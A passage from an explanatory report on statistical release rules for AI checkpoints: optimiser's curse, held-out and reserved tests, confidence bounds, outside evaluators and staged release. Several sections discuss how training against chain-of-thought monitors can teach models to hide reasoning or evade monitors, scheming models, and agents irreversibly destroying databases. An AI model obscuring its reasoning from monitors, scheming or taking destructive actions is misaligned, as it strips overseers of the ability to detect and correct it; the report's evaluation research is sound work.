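Even with 500 requests, lowering the sample limit from 5% to 3% in the example cuts the chance that any of the ten unsafe checkpoints passes from 89% to 1.5%, again assuming that the checkpoints' luck is independent. But the lower limit also leaves about a 19% chance that no checkpoint passes, although ten of them are safe.

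Luedtke and Ahmed tested the method on a delivery problem with 40 suppliers and 50 customers, where a plan had to meet every customer's demand at least 95% of the time. They solved the problem on ten samples for each setting and checked each plan on 250,000 new cases. The table shows how many of the ten plans met the true limit in the version with less variable demand.

| Failures allowed in the sample | 5,000 cases | 7,500 cases | 10,000 cases |
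|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.3% | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 3.6% | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With a sample limit at or close to 5%, they found no acceptable plans even on large samples. On another problem, with only yes/no decisions, they did not need to tighten the limit when the sample was large. Using the full 5% limit, 2 of 10 solutions were acceptable with 1,000 cases and all 10 with 7,500. The cheapest acceptable solution had a true risk of about 4.1%, and the gap between that and 5% probably left enough room for sampling error. A developer can't know in advance whether a list of 20 checkpoints has such a gap around the limit.

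They did not use their own formulas to set these sample sizes, because the formulas gave sizes too large to work with. Like Kleywegt and Shapiro, they recommend a held-out check on a much larger new sample, though this becomes impractical when the permitted risk is extremely small.

### Which tests to improve against and which to reserve

Larger samples and stricter limits do not help if training has taught the model to evade the test. Developers therefore have to decide which tests to train against, which to use for choosing between models, and which to keep out of both.

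In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train on a model's final output, but never on any technique for examining how the model arrived at it. Training on such a technique would teach the model to defeat it, and developers could no longer use it to notice misbehaviour.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* argues that developers should not rule out training on any measure of alignment in advance, because all alignment training relies on some imperfect measure. Instead, they should make sure that other measures, uncorrelated with those used in training, remain for validation. Two measures may be correlated because they miss the same misbehaviour or because training against one weakens the other, and researchers do not yet have a simple way to check for either.

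According to the post, training against probes is more acceptable than training against monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A developer can build new probes after training, from different data or layers of the model. But if training removes incriminating reasoning from the text, no monitor that reads the text will find it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The forum, an industry body, also warns that chain-of-thought monitors miss harms that do not require complex reasoning, so a developer who reserves the chain of thought still needs other reserved tests.

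*When should we train against a scheming monitor* points out that leaving known misbehaviour in a model may also be unsafe. The post weighs the chance that training will produce good behaviour that generalises against the risk that it will select a schemer that is harder to detect. As in MacDermott's example, the choice depends on how often training corrects a model and how often it only disguises the problem, and neither is known.

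A recent experiment shows how a developer can divide safety tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. For each kind of failure, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test examples. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They did not use a third kind of test, simulated conversations run with an auditing tool called Petri, to develop or choose methods.

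The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost all of the Petri audits. Nobody had used those audits to choose the methods, so the optimiser's curse cannot explain the improvement, though the audits and benchmarks may miss the same problems. The researchers note that the top benchmark score for each failure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150. They also found that improvements did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, which is a reason to develop on several benchmarks as well as reserving others.

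A test can stop working even if it is kept out of training. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that, in one small model and one coding environment, training against one monitor sometimes made others worse at telling cheating from honest work. Sometimes a held-out monitor could still tell them apart but gave cheating lower suspicion scores than before, and a new threshold would then restore much of its value. The evidence is preliminary, and training against the stronger monitors often left the others no worse. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* similarly finds that training on outputs alone can make a model's written reasoning look safer than it is.

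Developers therefore need to check a reserved test on known examples of good and bad behaviour from the newly trained model before they rely on its results. Running the reserved test several times during training would reveal a decline earlier. But if the developer changes the training in response to each result, the search also begins to optimise for the test.

Mistakes in the training software can also expose a reserved signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the chains of thought of Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the oversight signal in training. One error went unnoticed for a long time. Developers who reserve a test therefore also have to check what data the training process received.

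## Setting the rule for release

A developer with a clean held-out score can still spoil the release decision if they see the score before choosing what counts as a pass, because a policy that misses one standard will often meet another. Writing the rule down before anyone runs the final test guards against this.

### What to settle before the final test

For a choice among 20 checkpoints with 500 selection items and 1,000 held-out items, the written rule might look like this.

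| Decision | Entry for the checkpoint example |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | The top scorer on the selection set, with its prompt, tools, sampling settings and filters |
| Policies that may run on the held-out set | The frozen policy, and the deployed checkpoint for comparison |
| Release threshold | A true pass rate of 70% |
| Accepted error | At most a 5% chance of releasing a checkpoint at or below the threshold |
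| Looks at the result | One, after all 1,000 items |
| If the policy fails | The deployed checkpoint stays, and the held-out items become selection items |
| What the developer reports | Both scores, the confidence limit, the number of candidates and every look at the held-out set |

The threshold should come from the policy's intended use. For a coding agent, it might be the pass rate below which checking the agent's work takes longer than doing the job by hand. A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the selection scores will be inclined to choose one that the selected policy meets.

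The entry on the frozen policy matters because testers often receive more than one version of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Tests on an early checkpoint can reveal problems in time to fix them, but only tests on the final candidate count towards a release rule. If the developer compresses the model or changes a filter after the final test, the score is for a different policy from the one released.

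### Comparing the lower confidence bound with the threshold

Suppose the winning checkpoint scores 74.0% on the selection set and then passes 715 of 1,000 held-out items, or 71.5%. That is above the 70% threshold, but its one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is about 69.1%. A checkpoint with a true value below 69.1% would have less than a 5% chance of scoring so high. True values between 69.1% and 70% remain plausible, so the checkpoint has not met the threshold. A checkpoint with a true value of exactly 70% would score 71.5% or more about 16% of the time.

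The checkpoint has to pass at least 725 items for the lower bound to reach 70%. The table compares this rule with one that releases any checkpoint scoring at least 70% on the held-out items.

| True pass rate | Chance of release if the score must reach 70% | Chance of release if the lower bound must reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 69% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 52% | 4% |
| 71% | 77% | 16% |
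| 72% | 92% | 38% |
| 73% | 98% | 65% |
| 74% | over 99% | 87% |

If release depends on the score alone, a checkpoint that is one point too weak passes a quarter of the time. Using the lower bound nearly eliminates that error, but it also blocks most checkpoints that are one or two points better than they need to be. The developer could have predicted this, because selection inflates the winning score by an average of 1.0 to 1.7 points in this example. A winner at 74.0% therefore probably has a true value of 72% or 73%, and its chance of passing was only about even. A developer who does this calculation first may decide to collect more items before running the test.

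The bound must also describe performance on new items. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar items outside it. If a checkpoint gives the same answers every time, 71.5% is its exact accuracy on these 1,000 items, with no margin of error. An interval computed this way would easily clear the threshold but be useless for deciding on release.

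When the danger lies above the threshold, as in tests for hazardous capabilities, the developer should use the upper bound instead. A recent case came in August 2026, when Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of its report Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

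An estimate of 1.97 doesn't show that the true value is below 2 unless the uncertainty is tiny. Much of the uncertainty here was about how to interpret the evidence, so no standard formula would have given an upper bound. The company could still have reported a range.

### How costs set the error rate

The usual 5% is a convention, and a developer can do better by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $C_r$ be the cost of releasing a checkpoint that is below the threshold and $C_w$ the cost of withholding one that is above it. If $P$ is the probability that this checkpoint is below the threshold, releasing it has an expected cost of $P\,C_r$ and withholding it has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,C_w$. Release is the cheaper choice when

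$$P < \frac{C_w}{C_r + C_w}.$$

A limit of 5% makes sense if a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the two are equally bad, the limit is 50%, and the score only has to be above 70%.

If every true value was equally plausible before the test, a score of 71.5% means there is about a 15% chance that the checkpoint's true value is below 70%. Releasing it would be reasonable if a wrong release did less than about six times as much harm as a wrong refusal. This rule treats every shortfall as equally bad, though a checkpoint at 69.9% does hardly more harm than one at 70%. If harm and benefit instead grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold, release would be reasonable as long as each point below 70% did less than about 15 times as much harm as each point above it did good.

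When a bad policy could cause severe harm, the error rate should be lower, but this also makes good policies more likely to fail the test. At 1%, the checkpoint would have to pass 734 of the 1,000 items, and a checkpoint with a true value of 74% would fail about a third of the time, compared with 13% at the 5% level. Reducing both the chance of releasing a bad policy and the chance of rejecting a good one requires more test items.

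### When the deployed version is the better standard

A developer who withholds the new checkpoint for missing the threshold leaves users with the deployed one, which may do even worse on the same test. Suppose the deployed checkpoint passes 690 of the same 1,000 items. The new checkpoint passes 55 items that the deployed one fails and fails 30 that the deployed one passes. The gain is 2.5 points, with a lower bound of about 1.0 point. This is fairly convincing evidence that the new checkpoint is better, even though the test has not shown that it exceeds 70%.

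Whether to release a routine upgrade should usually depend on how it compares with the deployed version. That comparison is also more precise than an estimate of the upgrade's absolute performance. Absolute performance matters more when there is no earlier version, when customers or regulators have been promised a certain level, or when the new version will do work that the old one was never trusted with. For example, a more capable agent that deletes files as rarely as its predecessor may still do more damage, because people give it access to more files.

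Comparing each release with the last can also let standards slip. To show that a new model is no less safe than the old one, a developer has to allow some margin, since no finite test can prove that two rates are equal. If each release may be up to one point worse than the last, ten releases could lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule. A fixed floor, or a comparison with an unchanging reference version, prevents this.

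In July 2026, Apollo Research, a safety lab, made this kind of comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). Apollo tested the model for deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

### What to do when the checkpoint misses the threshold

Under the written rule, the developer keeps the deployed checkpoint and doesn't release the new one. The developer might still want to test more items, try the runner-up or release the checkpoint for only some kinds of task. Each of these gives an inadequate policy another chance to pass. The table shows how often at least one test would wrongly succeed if every true pass rate were exactly 70%, and what pass mark would bring that rate back to 5%.

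| Next step | Chance of a wrong pass with a 5% test each time | Pass mark that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1,000 items and test all 2,000 together | 8% | 729 of the first 1,000, or 1,441 of all 2,000 |
| Test the runner-up on the same 1,000 items | 7.5% | 729 of 1,000 for either checkpoint |
| Release for any of five task types that passes, with 200 items each | 23% | 156 of 200 for a task type |

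More items help only if the developer planned for them. If the rule had allowed a second look from the start, the checkpoint would have missed the first mark of 729 passes and would then need 726 passes from the next 1,000 items. If its true value is 71.5%, it has a 23% chance of getting them. To have an 80% chance of showing that a checkpoint with that true value exceeds 70%, the developer would need about 5,700 items in a single test. The betting tests described earlier allow a look after every item, but they need even more items.

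The runner-up and the winner share most of their chance error, so testing the runner-up adds less error than testing an independent candidate would. But the runner-up scored lower on the selection set, and the developer has little reason to expect it to do better on the held-out items. Retraining until a checkpoint passes repeats this step with new candidates, without limit.

A narrower release is risky if the developer uses the evaluation results to choose which task types to include. Suppose the checkpoint's true pass rate is 71.5% on each of five task types. With 200 items per type, the highest-scoring type would score about 75% on average. This is the optimiser's curse again, with task types in place of candidates. A developer who has named one task type in advance can test it at the full 5% significance level, but with only 200 items the checkpoint would need a much higher score to pass.

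The developer could also keep all the task types and require a person to approve each of the agent's changes. This involves no claim about the pass rate, but it reduces the harm from a wrong release and so changes the error rate the developer should accept. Serving fewer users doesn't by itself change that rate, because it reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion.

If the 70% threshold is a promise to customers, money is probably better spent looking for a better checkpoint than collecting 5,700 items to confirm a margin of 1.5 points. The 1,000 used items can help in that search, and a new checkpoint with a true value of 74% would have an 87% chance of passing on 1,000 fresh items. If the developer only wanted an upgrade, the threshold was the wrong criterion, and the next rule should compare the new checkpoint with the deployed version. But switching criteria now would give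 the current checkpoint a second way to pass the same test.

### What current guidance covers

Public guidance covers the earlier steps of this procedure in more detail than the final decision. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* groups the practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

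NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, built on that draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to tune prompts and settings on different data from the items used for the final score, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends keeping two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and not looking at the final items while tuning. It also advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to report standard errors or confidence intervals.

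A developer who followed those percentages with 1,500 items would have 300 to 450 for the final test. A checkpoint must score 74.7% on 300 items to show that it exceeds 70%, compared with 72.5% on 1,000. The split is better suited to an evaluator looking for a model's best performance than to a developer who must prove that a model reaches a required level. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, however, and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

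Recording the discarded settings is probably the most useful of these recommendations here, because readers need that record to estimate the optimiser's curse. But NAAIMES does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of how models tend to behave, so it gives no release threshold, accepted error rate or limit on the number of finalists.

According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions, so an inflated winning score clearly fails that standard. The requirement is general, so someone still has to choose the number of items and the acceptable error.

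Developers' safety claims are hard to check for the same reason. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, but readers can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A published release rule would be the kind of claim Cotra wants, at least for properties that a test can measure.

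### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can hold test items that the developer has never seen, so no one has to trust the developer to keep the data separate. In July 2026, NIST started a service that tests models on data that only NIST and the data's provider can see, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). It began with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting scores to carry over to new data and tasks.

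NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also keeps some test items private. When it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with American models, two of its nine benchmarks were held out, including a software engineering test it had built.

Hiding the test items does not remove the optimiser's curse if a developer submits many checkpoints and releases the one with the best result. The evaluator therefore has to limit submissions or report how many there were. Someone inside the company can also count the checkpoints that were never submitted.

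Several companies have recently given outside evaluators access. Anthropic and others pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI presents its programme as meeting its commitments under the accord.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Without that evidence, readers can't check the reasoning behind the conclusions. The number of candidates and the size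 of the held-out set would reveal little to competitors, so a company could reasonably agree never to redact them.

OpenAI announced its arrangement in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive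 than that promise.

Even so, OpenAI has said that the assessors receive model checkpoints and evaluation data where an assessment needs them. This should let the assessors find out how many versions the company compared when selecting a model, and on which items.

One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the model do not elicit subversion, meaning covert action against its developers' intentions. To turn this into a release rule, OpenAI and Apollo would have to specify the number of attempts and the highest failure rate they would accept. If 500 independent attempts produced no subversion, the true rate on attempts of that kind could still be as high as about 0.6%.

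### Staged release and monitoring

Some developers may reasonably doubt that a larger final test is worth running, since they can instead release the new checkpoint to a few users, monitor the results and expand the release if it goes well. Real requests come from the distribution the developer cares about, and making a test set larger doesn't remove its differences from real use. Of the nine-point drop diagnosed earlier, four points came from the new source of items, and collecting more items from the old source would never have revealed them.

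Live requests are also plentiful. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day, and the developer sends a random 1% to the new checkpoint and another 1% to the old one. An 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gain requires about 4,100 requests per checkpoint, which takes just over four days to collect. Running both checkpoints on the same held-out items would require only about 830 items, but somebody has to write and grade them.

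Monitoring can also pick up failures that nobody thought to test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns of a gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance in deployment, and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. NIST's report AI 800-4 (2026) calls monitoring after deployment necessary but describes its best practices and validated methods as nascent. Real requests seldom come with a correct answer to check against, and users don't report every failure. The plan for expansion also needs a written rule, because a developer who checks the results every morning and expands after the first good day repeats the mistake of stopping a test on a lucky result.

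Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a final test may also come too late. Companies use models internally long before they release them, and Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026 responded to this kind of risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies gave access to their most capable internal models at the time, whether or not a release was due. A developer can apply the same idea by setting separate rules for internal use, limited release and general release, with fresh items for each.

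For most products, a modest held-out test followed by a staged release is probably better than a very large test followed by a full release. This doesn't hold for harms that the developer can't undo, because a staged release reveals a failure only after it has happened. Suppose an agent permanently destroys a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks. In a ten-day first stage at 1,000 tasks a day, it would destroy one database on average. But it would have a 37% chance of destroying none, and the developer would then expand the release to all 100,000 daily tasks, where the agent would destroy about ten databases a day.

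The developer has to find failures that would cause irreversible harm in simulated environments, where they do no damage, using many of the requests that could trigger them. It should set a much lower error rate for these tests than for an ordinary upgrade, and release the policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is acceptable. Backups and restricted permissions can make some irreversible harms reversible, and a staged release then becomes reasonable again. Publishing a model's weights makes harms harder to reverse because the developer can't recall them. If the acceptable failure rate is one in a million, a test without failures would need about three million independent items. For the worst harms, the developer therefore also needs safeguards that still work when the policy fails.
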